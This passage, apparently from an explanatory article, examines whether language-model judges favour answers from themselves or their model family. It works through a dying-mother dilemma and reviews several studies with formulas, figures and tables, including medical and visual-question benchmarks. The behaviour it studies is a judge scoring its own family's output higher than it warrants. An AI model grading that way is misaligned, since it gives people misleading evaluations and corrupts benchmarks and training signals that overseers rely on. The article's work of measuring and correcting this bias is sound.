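# Do language-model judges favour their own and their family's answers to ethical questions?

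## What does it mean for a language-model judge to favour its own family?

A language-model judge is a large language model that scores, ranks or compares answers from language models. The model whose answer it grades is the respondent. A family is a group of models from one developer that share a line of training, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini or Alibaba's Qwen models. Models from the same family serve as both judges and respondents, so a judge often grades its own answers or those of another model in its family. Researchers have asked since 2023 whether judges grade these answers fairly. The question is hardest to settle for value-laden responses, whose merit depends partly on which values should take priority, such as honesty over kindness.

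### Why models grade models

People use model judges mainly because human ones are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues treated human evaluation as the gold standard and looked for a cheaper substitute. Most of their test questions were open-ended and had no reference answer, so no simple program could mark the replies. Older automatic measures, which count the words a reply shares with a reference answer, also fail on such questions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, matched human preferences more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. It also explained its choices in writing.

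The volume of grading has since grown well past what a panel of people could handle. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a study of medical answers, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) used model judges to make 13,760 judgments, each covering eight answers. They call human review at that scale untenable, but they also point out that the evaluation becomes circular when a model grades what it wrote.

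### A dilemma and three answers

Ruth has a few days to live. She asks her friend Daniel whether her estranged son has replied to her letter. Her son has told Daniel that he read it and will not come. Daniel asks a chatbot whether he should tell her. Here are three answers he might get.

- **Answer A.** Tell her. She asked you a direct question, and she has a few days in which the answer still matters. Say it gently, and stay with her afterwards.
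- **Answer B.** Don't tell her. She can do nothing with the answer now except grieve over it. Say you have heard nothing yet, and stay with her.
- **Answer C.** This is a painful position to be in, and there is no perfect answer. A lot depends on how Ruth is feeling and on what she really wants to know. On balance I would lean towards telling her, gently and at her own pace, while recognising that others who love her might reasonably choose differently.

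A and B differ in their verdict, the course of action they recommend, but they are about the same length and equally blunt. A and C share a verdict but differ in register, the habitual manner of writing. C opens with sympathy, hedges, allows for disagreement and is about twice as long. If a judge scores C above A, the recommendation to tell Ruth cannot be the reason, because both answers make it. If it scores A above B, the verdict is the most likely reason. Real answers from two different models usually differ in both verdict and register, as B and C do, so a judge's preference between them does not show what caused it.

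### Scoring, comparing and checking

The simplest way to use a judge is to show it the dilemma and one answer and ask for a rating, say from 1 to 5. Zheng and colleagues warn that this can miss fine differences between two answers, and that absolute scores may shift when the judge changes. Instead of using only the printed rating, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, average the five possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigns to it. This average can show that a judge leans towards A or C even when it prints "4" for both.

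In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This works well when the answers are close in quality, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of respondents. Three answers to Daniel's question make only three pairs, but answers from 24 models would make 276. Ranking is a similar format. Ansari and colleagues had each judge score eight answers on five criteria and then rank them from best to worst, and the ranking did not have to follow the scores.

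Rubric-based grading breaks the job into small yes-or-no questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) describe it as an increasingly popular alternative to overall scores in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. *MoReBench* (2025) applies it to a thousand moral dilemmas. Experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma and weighted them from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A model judge then checks the respondent's reasoning or final answer against every criterion. For Ruth's case, a criterion might be "notes that Ruth asked the question herself", which A meets but B doesn't.

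That example shows how easily a rubric could favour one verdict. *MoReBench* checks for this. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote strong reasoning for one conclusion and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The two sets' scores did not differ significantly, which is decent evidence that the rubrics allow for both A and B. However, humans wrote all of the reasoning, so the check does not test how the judge treats text from its own family.

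Zheng and colleagues also describe giving the judge a worked solution to compare against, which helps with mathematics. But nobody could write a worked solution to Daniel's question without first deciding whether honesty or kindness should take priority. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday value dilemmas, instead gives the judge, which its prompt calls an "ethical referee model", four possible courses of action and a list of reasons for each. The judge decides which courses the answer agrees with, then counts how many of the listed reasons it covers under headings such as risk and responsibility. Judges could still interpret the same answer differently. Answer C leans towards telling Ruth but allows that others might not, so one judge could match it to a single option and another to two.

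### Self-preference and family preference

Self-preference means that a judge rates its own output higher than the output warrants. Researchers have judged what an output warrants by using other judges, human raters and, where one exists, a known right answer. Panickssery and colleagues say a judge shows self-preference when it scores its own text above other texts that people consider equally good. They use "self" to mean only that the same underlying model wrote and graded the text, and they don't claim that the model has any notion of itself. A judge can therefore prefer its own text without identifying it as its own. Words such as "favour" here likewise describe only a pattern in scores.

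A judge that picks its own answer may be right to do so. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, call the preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is objectively better and harmful when it is objectively worse. They could distinguish the two because they used mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. They note that quality and bias are much harder to separate on subjective tasks.

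Family preference is a judge's tendency to overrate the output of other models in its family. Suppose GPT-5 wrote answer C. If GPT-5 then overrates C as a judge, that is self-preference. If the smaller GPT-5 Mini overrates it, that is family preference. A Gemini model would be an outside judge, one from a different family than the respondent. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) estimates separate terms for a judge's preference for its own text and for text from other models in its family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel in which no judge graded its own writing, so that only family preference could show up. Other names for these tendencies in the literature are self-bias, self-enhancement bias and family-bias.

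It isn't always clear which models belong to the same family. Pombal and colleagues treat two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model as relatives, which is uncontroversial. But developers also train models on text that other models produced, or on much the same data as their competitors, and Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some degree. A judge from a different developer may therefore still be related to the model it judges, and how to measure that relatedness is still an open question.

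### Other reasons for a high score

Judge leniency is how generously a judge scores everyone. Suppose GPT-5 gives a 5 to its own answer C and to answers A and B, which came from other families, while outside judges give all three a 4. GPT-5 is then being lenient to all three rather than favouring its own answer. The measure defined by Pombal and colleagues counts overrating oneself as bias only if it exceeds the overrating of unrelated models. Taking the judge's leniency and the respondent's average strength out of a score leaves the judge-respondent interaction, which is where favouritism would appear. Pairwise comparison removes leniency by design, since each contest can have only one winner.

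Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its position. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two answers, one from GPT-3.5 and one from a model called Vicuna. GPT-4 chose GPT-3.5's answer when it came first and Vicuna's when they swapped the order. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, also tended to prefer whichever answer was labelled "Assistant A". A common remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the winner changes. Awuni and colleagues note that counting these pairs as ties also removes any family preference they contain. Position bias can also occur without pairwise comparison. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that when a rubric lists several possible scores, judges tend to pick options at particular places in the list.

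Length bias is a preference for an answer because of its length. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword the list items without adding information, and put the reworded items before the originals. Every judge they tried sometimes rated the padded version higher. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a Llama judge leaned towards longer answers, a Claude judge leaned towards shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. If a family's judges favour a certain length and its models write answers of that length, length bias will look exactly like family preference.

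A longer answer can get a higher rubric score even when the judge makes no mistake, because it has more chances to meet a criterion. *MoReBench* therefore reports a second score that corrects for length. On Daniel's question, C would probably meet more criteria than A just by mentioning Ruth's feelings and the other people who love her.

Moral vocabulary may work similarly. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) had model judges sort answers to six dilemmas, including one about a doctor and telling the truth, into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The stages run from avoiding punishment up to universal principles, and the judges placed most answers near the top. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have been matching the language of principle, since developers train both judges and respondents towards it. Adding a sentence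 about Ruth's dignity and autonomy to answer A might raise its stage without changing its advice on what Daniel should do.

Value agreement differs from all of these. A judge shows it when it scores A above B because it would also tell Ruth, and would still prefer A if a rival company's model or a human had written it. This can look like family preference, because models from one developer may tend towards the same verdicts. Whether it counts as bias is a separate question.

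### "Self-enhancement" in the MT-Bench study

The concern dates from the first wave of benchmarks that used model judges. Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, in June 2023, together with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. They borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for the possibility that judges favour their own answers. They looked for this bias by comparing six models' win rates under model judges with their win rates under human judges.

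Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 seemed to rate their own answers more favourably than people did. But both models also rated some other models' answers more favourably than people did, and GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. The researchers concluded that with so little data and such small differences, their study "cannot determine" whether the bias exists. They added that a controlled experiment would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

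Later papers often cite the study as if it had settled the matter. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), for example, lists self-enhancement among the biases the study documented and describes it as inflated scores for the judge's whole family. The study was about whether a judge favours its own answers, and it left that question open.

### When the score is the only measurement

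If a judge of computer code is biased, people can eventually discover this by running the code, but they can't test an answer to an ethical question that way. On a value benchmark, the judge's score is often the only measurement, so any bias in the judge directly affects the result.

Petrova and Burden's benchmark shows why a judge's bias towards its own family would matter. They put 24 models through 904 scenarios that test honesty, manipulation, acceptance of human oversight and similar traits. One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, checked each response against pass and fail criteria and scored it from 1 to 5. Claude models took the top two places, and one of them was the judge itself. Claude models may behave better under pressure, but a judge that favours Claude's way of handling such situations could produce the same ranking. Many readers will see only the ranking, and they can't tell from it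 which explanation is right. Petrova and Burden compared the judge's scores with human ratings on 50 scenarios, found strong agreement, and report negligible bias when Claude judges Claude.

Cost is one reason benchmarks use judges from the same family as some of the models they test. *MoReBench* uses OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b as its judge because it was nearly as accurate as the best candidate, GPT-5, at about one-eightieth of the price. GPT-5 and GPT-oss models are also among the respondents. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models to be the most popular judges in medical benchmarking. If those judges favour GPT answers, the benchmarks that use them will share that bias, so they can agree with one another without confirming their results.

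Developers also use judges' ratings to train models, and Pombal and colleagues warn of a loop in which models improve by their own standards without getting better at the task. On Daniel's question, a new model could learn to answer like C because its judge writes like C.

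## How can favouritism be told apart from better answers?

Suppose GPT-5 wrote answer C, the gentle, hedged reply to Daniel, and then, as a judge, ranked it above nine in ten rival answers. C may have won so often because it is a good answer, because GPT-5 favours its own answers, or for both reasons.

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues shows why win rates can be a misleading measure of favouritism. Eight judges ranked answers to 620 clinical questions, including their own, without seeing who had written them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 percent of competing answers, while Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own above only 30.2 percent. The other judges also put Claude's answers near the top and Qwen's near the bottom, so the gap between those figures is weak evidence that Claude favours itself more than Qwen does.

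### The same answer, a different judge

A fairer test keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. Ansari and colleagues call their version Answer Rank Bias. With J judges, and r(k) standing for the rank that judge k gives to model j's answer, it is:

Answer Rank Bias = [sum of r(k) over all judges k other than j] / (J − 1) − r(j)

The bias is the average rank from the other judges minus the rank from the model that wrote the answer. First place is rank 1, so a positive result means the model put its own answer closer to first than the others did on average. Say eight models answer Daniel's question and GPT-5 ranks its own answer, C, second. The other seven judges rank C third, third, fourth, fourth, fourth, fifth and fifth, which averages to 4. The bias is 4 − 2 = 2 places. The quality of C can't explain this difference, because all eight judges ranked the same text.

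On this measure, Claude Opus 5 has a bias of 0.97 places and Qwen 3.5 122B a bias of 0.73. Average ranks calculated from the win rates show that Claude ranked its own answers at about 1.04, while the other judges ranked them at about 2.01. Qwen ranked its own at about 5.89, and the others ranked them at about 6.62. The two judges moved their own answers up by similar amounts, although Claude's nearly always won and Qwen's usually lost. Claude's bias could not have exceeded about 1.01 places, because the other judges ranked its answers at 2.01 and nothing can rank above first.

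The same subtraction works with scores, but the result then also depends on how lenient the judge is overall. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. A judge that scores every model harshly can do both. Ranks avoid this problem because every judge assigns the same eight places.

Ansari and colleagues probably underestimate the biases slightly, because they count all seven other models as outside judges even though one always belongs to the respondent's family. If that model also overrates the answer, it pulls the outside judges' average towards the respondent's own ranking.

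A larger limitation is that the formula uses the other judges as the standard. If seven judges all favour long answers, a judge that ranks its own short answer first may be the only one that assessed it correctly. Physicians could settle this for clinical questions, but they have not finished reviewing the answers.

### Comparing families

Awuni and colleagues worked out why the obvious way to measure family preference goes wrong. They used four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 open-ended prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders. Four families make six pairs, so the design has 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges).

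A win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and each answer's score is averaged over the two orders. If a judge picks a different winner when the order changes, each answer gets 0.5. Support, P(j, c), is the average score that judge family j gives to respondent family c. The two scores in each pair add up to 1, so a judge family's support for the four families always adds up to 2.

A simple test is to take the support a judge gives its own family and subtract the average support it gives the other three. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620 and the others an average of 0.460, a difference of 0.160, so it looks heavily biased on this test. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others an average of 0.501, a difference of −0.004, so it looks fair.

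To see the mistake, split each support figure into four parts:

P(j, c) = m + a(j) + b(c) + g(j, c)

Here m is the overall mean, a(j) is judge j's leniency, b(c) is the average strength of respondent family c, and g(j, c) is the interaction between the two. Each judge's support averages 0.5, so m is 0.5 and a(j) is zero. The strengths sum to zero across families. The interactions sum to zero across families for each judge, and across judges for each family.

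A judge from family f therefore gives its own family 0.5 + b(f) + g(f, f). Its support has to total 2, so the other three families get an average of 0.5 − [b(f) + g(f, f)]/3. Subtracting one from the other gives the naive score:

Naive score = 4/3 × [b(f) + g(f, f)]

The measure of favouritism shouldn't include b(f), which reflects how good family f's answers are. This term makes a judge from a strong family look biased just for rating its family's good answers highly, and it can hide a real bias in a judge from a weak family.

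The correction is to keep the respondent family and change the judge. Take the support that family f gets from its own judge and subtract the average it gets from the other three judges. All four figures contain 0.5 + b(f), which cancels. The interactions for one respondent add up to zero, so the other three average −g(f, f)/3, and what remains is:

Corrected score = 4/3 × g(f, f)

| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Corrected score |
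|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

(The Llama row is out by 0.001 because of rounding.)

With answer strength removed, Qwen and Yi have the same score, 0.076. Qwen's naive score of 0.160 was this interaction plus 0.084 for strong answers, and Yi's naive score of −0.004 was the interaction minus 0.080 for weak ones. Across the four families, the naive score correlated at 0.95 with answer strength, so it mostly measured which family wrote the best answers.

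Overall, judges gave their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than they gave other families (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). The naive scores also average 6.7 points, because the strengths cancel across the panel. So the naive method can still detect that a panel has a family preference, but it is likely to attribute that preference to the wrong family.

The size of the lift depends on how the researchers handle unstable verdicts. On 55.4 percent of pairs, judges picked a different winner when the order of the answers changed, and those pairs contribute nothing to the lift. On the remaining pairs the lift was 21.1 points, although that subset contains far more verdicts from steady judges such as Qwen than from Gemma. The lift was positive in all 72 combinations of settings that Awuni and colleagues tried, ranging from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen judge cut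 the main estimate from 6.7 to 3.7 points.

Three researchers also compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. One failed quality criteria set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. If the language-model judges were only rewarding better answers, adding the human verdict to the statistical model should have shrunk the same-family effect. Instead, the effect rose from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds on the 248 pairs with complete data.

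This check is weaker than it sounds. A judge from each family compared every pair, so whichever answer people preferred, one judge was related to the winner and the other to the loser. The design had already balanced quality, so adding the human verdict could hardly have made the effect smaller. The design itself provides a stronger argument. When the Qwen judge picks Qwen's answer and the Yi judge picks Yi's answer to the same prompt, they can't both be right about which is better, though the design doesn't show which judge is wrong.

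### Questions with a right answer

An answer key can show which judge is wrong. Chen and colleagues had 11 judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models. The tasks were 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from a general knowledge test (MMLU) and a set of programming exercises (MBPP+). To separate justified from harmful self-preference, they kept only the comparisons in which exactly one of the two answers was correct. They then calculated two figures for each judge:

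- **Legitimate self-preference ratio:** of the times the judge chose its own answer, the share in which that answer was correct.
- **Harmful self-preference propensity:** of the times its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, the share in which the judge chose its own anyway.

A judge can have a high legitimate ratio and a high harmful propensity at the same time. Suppose its own answer is correct in 90 of 100 comparisons, and it chooses its own answer in all 90 and in 8 of the other 10. Its legitimate ratio is 90/98, or 92 percent, and its harmful propensity is 8/10, or 80 percent.

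The strongest judges behaved much like this. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55 percent of all its comparisons on the maths problems. When it did so and only one answer was correct, its own was correct about 97 percent of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86 percent of the time, and every time against five of the seven other models.

Better problem-solvers also chose their own answers more often overall, with a correlation of 0.80 on the maths problems. A researcher who looked only at how often judges did so would have called the most accurate judges the most biased. Most of those judges' self-preference was justified, and it was harmful only on the few problems they got wrong.

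### When the judge doesn't know the answer

How bad 86 percent is depends on what an impartial judge would score. An impartial judge would score zero if it always recognised the correct solution, but 50 percent if it couldn't solve the problems and guessed at random. Guessing is a real possibility because the harmful propensity counts only problems that the judge itself got wrong.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, supplied the missing comparison. They start with a problem that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. Then they replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer to the same problem from a third model, and record the probability again. The judge didn't write this stand-in, so votes for it can't be self-preference. The difference is the part that depends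 on authorship:

Surplus = probability of voting for its own wrong answer − probability of voting for another model's wrong answer

On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 54.1 percent. This is an average of vote probabilities, so it isn't directly comparable with the 86 percent above. It voted for other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 34 percent, which leaves a surplus of 20.0 points. The small model Llama 3.2 3B voted for its own wrong answers with a probability of 30.6 percent. Its surplus was −5.1 points, so it was slightly more likely to vote for other models' mistakes than for its own.

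Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to the experiments of four earlier studies, including those of Chen and colleagues. They used 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the control accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

They attribute the 89.6 percent to the judges' uncertainty because they found that a judge's votes were about as uncertain when its own answer was in the comparison as when a stand-in was. Uncertainty seems the most likely explanation, but the control alone shows only that most of these votes had nothing to do with who wrote the answer. A judge misled by confident-sounding mistakes, whoever wrote them, would produce the same result.

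The control removed about 99 percent of measured self-preference on the maths problems, but 79 percent on general instructions and 68 percent on a test of truthfulness, both of which are more open-ended. Ethical questions are closer to these open-ended tasks, so it would be a mistake to apply the 89.6 percent figure to them.

The open-ended figures are also less reliable. There was no independent answer key, so three other language models voted on which answer was better. A stand-in counted as equally bad if it also lost to the reference answer, by any margin. This may explain GPT-4's odd surplus of −17.8 points on news summaries. Its stand-ins came from later models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, and may have been better than GPT-4's own summaries even though both lost to the reference.

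### Which measures have this problem?

The criticism applies most directly to measures, such as the harmful propensity, that count how often a judge picks its own worse answer, on the assumption that an impartial judge never would. Replacing the answer key with votes from people or other models doesn't help, because a confused judge would still sometimes pick its own answer.

Measures that hold the answer fixed are less exposed, but an undecided judge can distort them too. A judge that chooses at random gives every family a support of 0.5. If the other judges rate its family below that, its random choices will look like favouritism. In the panel of Awuni and colleagues, the other judges gave Yi a support of 0.421, so a Yi judge choosing at random would have had a corrected score of 0.079. The real Yi judge scored 0.076, and it changed its winner on 53.4 percent of pairs when the answer order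 changed. Its apparent favouritism could therefore be the result of indecision.

Better answers could not explain Gemma's lift, because the Gemma judge gave Gemma 0.543 while the other judges put it below 0.5. The Qwen judge was the most consistent of the four, so part of its lift may come from being better at recognising that Qwen's answers were the strongest. Such differences in the judges' ability probably account for some of the overall 6.7-point lift, but the lift was larger on pairs where judges stuck to their choice, which suggests that they don't account for all of it.

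The same applies to Answer Rank Bias. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. The other judges place Qwen 3.5 122B's answers at 6.62 on average, so if Qwen ranked at random, it would score a bias of more than two places.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that undecided judges can produce the whole effect. Their task had no right answer. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities, without knowing which model had made each one. Because every model chose from the same sentences, no judge could respond to another model's way of writing.

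Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model with separate terms for the judge's severity, the quality of the selections and self-preference. The estimate of self-preference was 0.181 points with all ten judges, but 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had put at least 81 percent of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

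The judges behind that average differed widely, with some leaning towards their own selections and others away from them. The experiment also removed wording altogether, so if judges favour their own family's way of writing, we would expect this result, and the preference could return when they grade ordinary text.

### Without an answer key

Chen and colleagues expect the patterns they found to carry over to subjective tasks, because whatever causes a model to favour its own text doesn't depend on whether an answer key exists. They also point out that many open-ended answers contain checkable claims. For example, an answer to Daniel could misreport what Ruth's son said, and a judge that overlooked this in its own family's answer would be making a clear mistake.

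The main question is whether to tell Ruth. Nobody can pick out the comparisons in which exactly one answer to it is correct, so neither the legitimate ratio nor the harmful propensity can be calculated. Nor can anyone identify a second answer that is just as bad as the judge's own, which the stand-in control requires. That leaves other judges and human raters as the only reference points.

Other model judges are inexpensive and can score the same answer, but they may share each other's faults. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that using several judges, reporting how well they agree and reversing the order of answers do not remove biases the judges share. In that study, model judges' ratings of how wordy a model was correlated at 0.87 with the length of its responses, compared with 0.44 for human raters. A panel of such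 judges would agree closely with one another and still differ from people.

Human ratings come from outside this circle. Spiliopoulou and colleagues build them into a regression, in which a judge's score depends on five things:

Judge's score = constant + judge's leniency + slope × human score + self-preference + family preference

The method also adjusts for which quality the judge is scoring. The slope shows how closely the judge's scores follow the human ratings. In the paper's example, the slope is 0.8 and self-preference is 0.25, so if people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to the one from another family and 0.65 to its own. Without the human ratings, we couldn't tell whether the judge scored its own answer higher because the answer was better or because of favouritism.

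This method depends on accurate quality ratings. Three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers in that study. Their agreement averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and reached 0.47 for helpfulness. All three gave the same score 81 percent of the time, but most scores were high, which makes agreement by chance more likely. When ratings are noisy, the regression corrects too little for quality, so some of a strong model's real advantage can be counted as self-preference.

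Spiliopoulou and colleagues got these figures after leaving out prompts they considered overly subjective, such as requests for a joke. Raters of Daniel's question would also disagree because some would put honesty first and others kindness, and more training wouldn't remove that disagreement. If three raters in five would tell Ruth, the average score for answer A will partly reflect who was in the group.

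## How large is the effect in ordinary grading?

Language-model judges usually grade answers for accuracy, completeness or usefulness, and the favouritism they show there gives a baseline for ethical questions. Awuni and colleagues measured a family lift of 6.7 percentage points on open-ended prompts. Other researchers have measured much larger effects, and some have found no effect or a judge that was harder on its own family.

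### Eight models and 620 clinical questions

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues at Stanford gives the most detailed evidence. It used 620 questions, across 30 specialties, that practising US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answered every question in the role of the relevant specialist, producing 4,960 answers.

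The same eight models then judged the answers, which they saw in random order and without names. They scored the answers on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them with no ties allowed.

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did. The average gap was 1.22 places out of a possible seven (95 percent confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

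| Judge | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own | Average rank it gave its own answers | Average rank from the other judges | Bias in places | Bias in score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
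| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.8% | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

(The two columns of average ranks follow from the win rates and the biases.)

Moving up one place in a list of eight means beating one more of the seven others, which adds about 14 percentage points to a win rate. The average bias of 1.22 places therefore equals about 17 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's bias equals 42. Awuni and colleagues' figure is much lower, at 6.7 points, partly because they counted unstable verdicts as ties.

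A bias this large can change which model wins. The eight judges together put Claude Opus 5 first, with an average rank of 1.89, and GPT-5.6 Terra second, with 3.37. But Terra ranked its own answers at 1.44 on average. First and second place add up to 3, so Opus can't have averaged better than 1.56 in Terra's rankings. If Terra had been the only judge, it would have come first.

Indecision can't explain the two GPT results. A judge that ranked at random would give any model's answers an average place of 4.5. The other judges placed Sol's answers at 4.7, so random ranking would produce a bias of only about 0.2 places for Sol, and a negative bias for Terra. The two Qwen results are less secure because the other judges placed both models' answers near the bottom, so random ranking would also make those models appear to favour themselves.

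Each model answered each question once, and each judge ranked each set of answers once. The confidence interval is narrow because there were many questions, but it doesn't show how much the results would change if the models wrote or judged the answers again.

### How Terra scored itself low and ranked itself high

Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7 percent of competing answers. Strict marking would explain how it could do both. The averages imply that the other judges gave Terra's answers about 4.4 out of 5, and Terra gave them about 3.7.

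Suppose the other judges score answer C, the gentle reply to Daniel, at 4.4 and the blunt answer A at 4.2. Terra, which wrote C, gives it 3.7 and gives A 3.1. Terra scores its own answer 0.7 points lower than the other judges do, but it scores A 1.1 points lower, so C still has the higher score. Terra's rankings may also have differed from the order of its scores, since the instructions asked judges to rank by overall clinical judgment.

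Looking only at scores would have led to the wrong conclusion about several judges. Terra would have seemed biased against itself, and Gemini 3.7 Flash would have seemed the most biased in its own favour.

### The other model in the family

Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did (95 percent confidence interval 1.23 to 1.31). They caution that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so on its own it can't show whether models also favour the answer from the other model in their family.

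Combining the two averages gives a rough answer. Let s be the number of places by which a model ranks its own answer above where the six judges from other families rank it, and let f be the same figure for the other model in its family. The family result is the average of the two:

(s + f) / 2 = 1.27

The self-preference result compares the model with all seven other judges. One of those seven is its relative, which pulls their average towards the model's own ranking by f/7:

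s − f/7 = 1.22

Solving these gives s ≈ 1.39 and f ≈ 1.16. If the relative had been impartial, the family figure would have been about 0.6. This calculation assumes the family average weights both judges equally, but it suggests that family preference was more than four-fifths as large as self-preference. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge of Sol's answers would probably remove little of the bias.

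The calculation can't show why related models rank each other's answers highly. They may write in similar ways, or they may apply similar standards for a good medical answer.

### Simulated consultations

The second half of the study used 200 practice cases from medical teaching. Each of the eight models played the physician, and Mistral Small 3.1, a model from outside the four families, played the patient. A full conversation had eight turns, four from each side. The judges ranked the physicians' side of the 1,600 conversations after two, four, six and eight turns.

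The average bias was 0.57 places at two turns, 0.53 at four, 0.62 at six and 0.61 at eight. Ansari and colleagues found no clear difference between the lengths (p = 0.17). All 32 combinations of judge and length gave a positive estimate, although three were not statistically significant.

The biases on conversations are about half the size of those on single answers, and the two GPT judges, Sol and Terra, account for roughly two-thirds of the drop. Sol's average bias fell from 2.94 places to 0.89, and Terra's from 2.22 to 0.84. The average for the other six judges fell from 0.77 to 0.49. One possible reason for the drop is that the same simulated patient supplied half the turns, which may have made the conversations more alike.

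Qwen 3.5 122B's bias towards its own conversations persisted as their quality changed. The judges ranked it first overall at two turns and last at eight. Its own rankings also reflected this decline, as the share of rivals it ranked below itself fell from 72.6 to 29.9 percent. But at every length, it ranked its own conversations between 0.38 and 0.62 places higher than the other judges did.

Longer text also ranked higher. Doubling the length of a single answer was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, and in conversations the gain was between 1.66 and 3.00 places. But length had no consistent relationship with favouritism. Models showed less self-preference on single answers that were longer than usual for them, and more on conversations that were longer than usual.

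### Marking against a reference answer

A judge should have less room for favouritism when it only has to compare an answer with the correct one. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Composition, Not Conversation* with 11 open-weight models that answer questions about pictures. Their benchmark has 300 questions, each with a reference answer, about 93 scenes. The models produced 158,400 conversations, and all 11 then marked every final answer, making 1.74 million judgments.

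All 11 models favoured their own answers, by an average of 2.6 percentage points, as measured by the judge-respondent interaction. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, favoured its own by 12.9 points. The average for the other ten was about 1.6 points.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B was also the least accurate respondent, answering 40.8 percent of questions correctly on the standard version of the task, compared with 46.3 percent for the next weakest model. A boost of 12.9 points is more than twice that gap, so a benchmark that let each model grade its own answers could easily rank the weakest models in the wrong order.

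Some of those 12.9 points may reflect indecision rather than favouritism, because an undecided judge raises weak respondents' scores and this judge, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, was itself the weakest respondent. Researchers could test this by checking whether it also overrated the second-weakest model.

The average of 2.6 points could also underestimate bias relative to outside judges. Eight of the 11 models belong to the Qwen family, so Teja and colleagues mostly compared Qwen judges with each other, and any preference the whole family shares would largely cancel out.

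### Captions, where judges have more freedom

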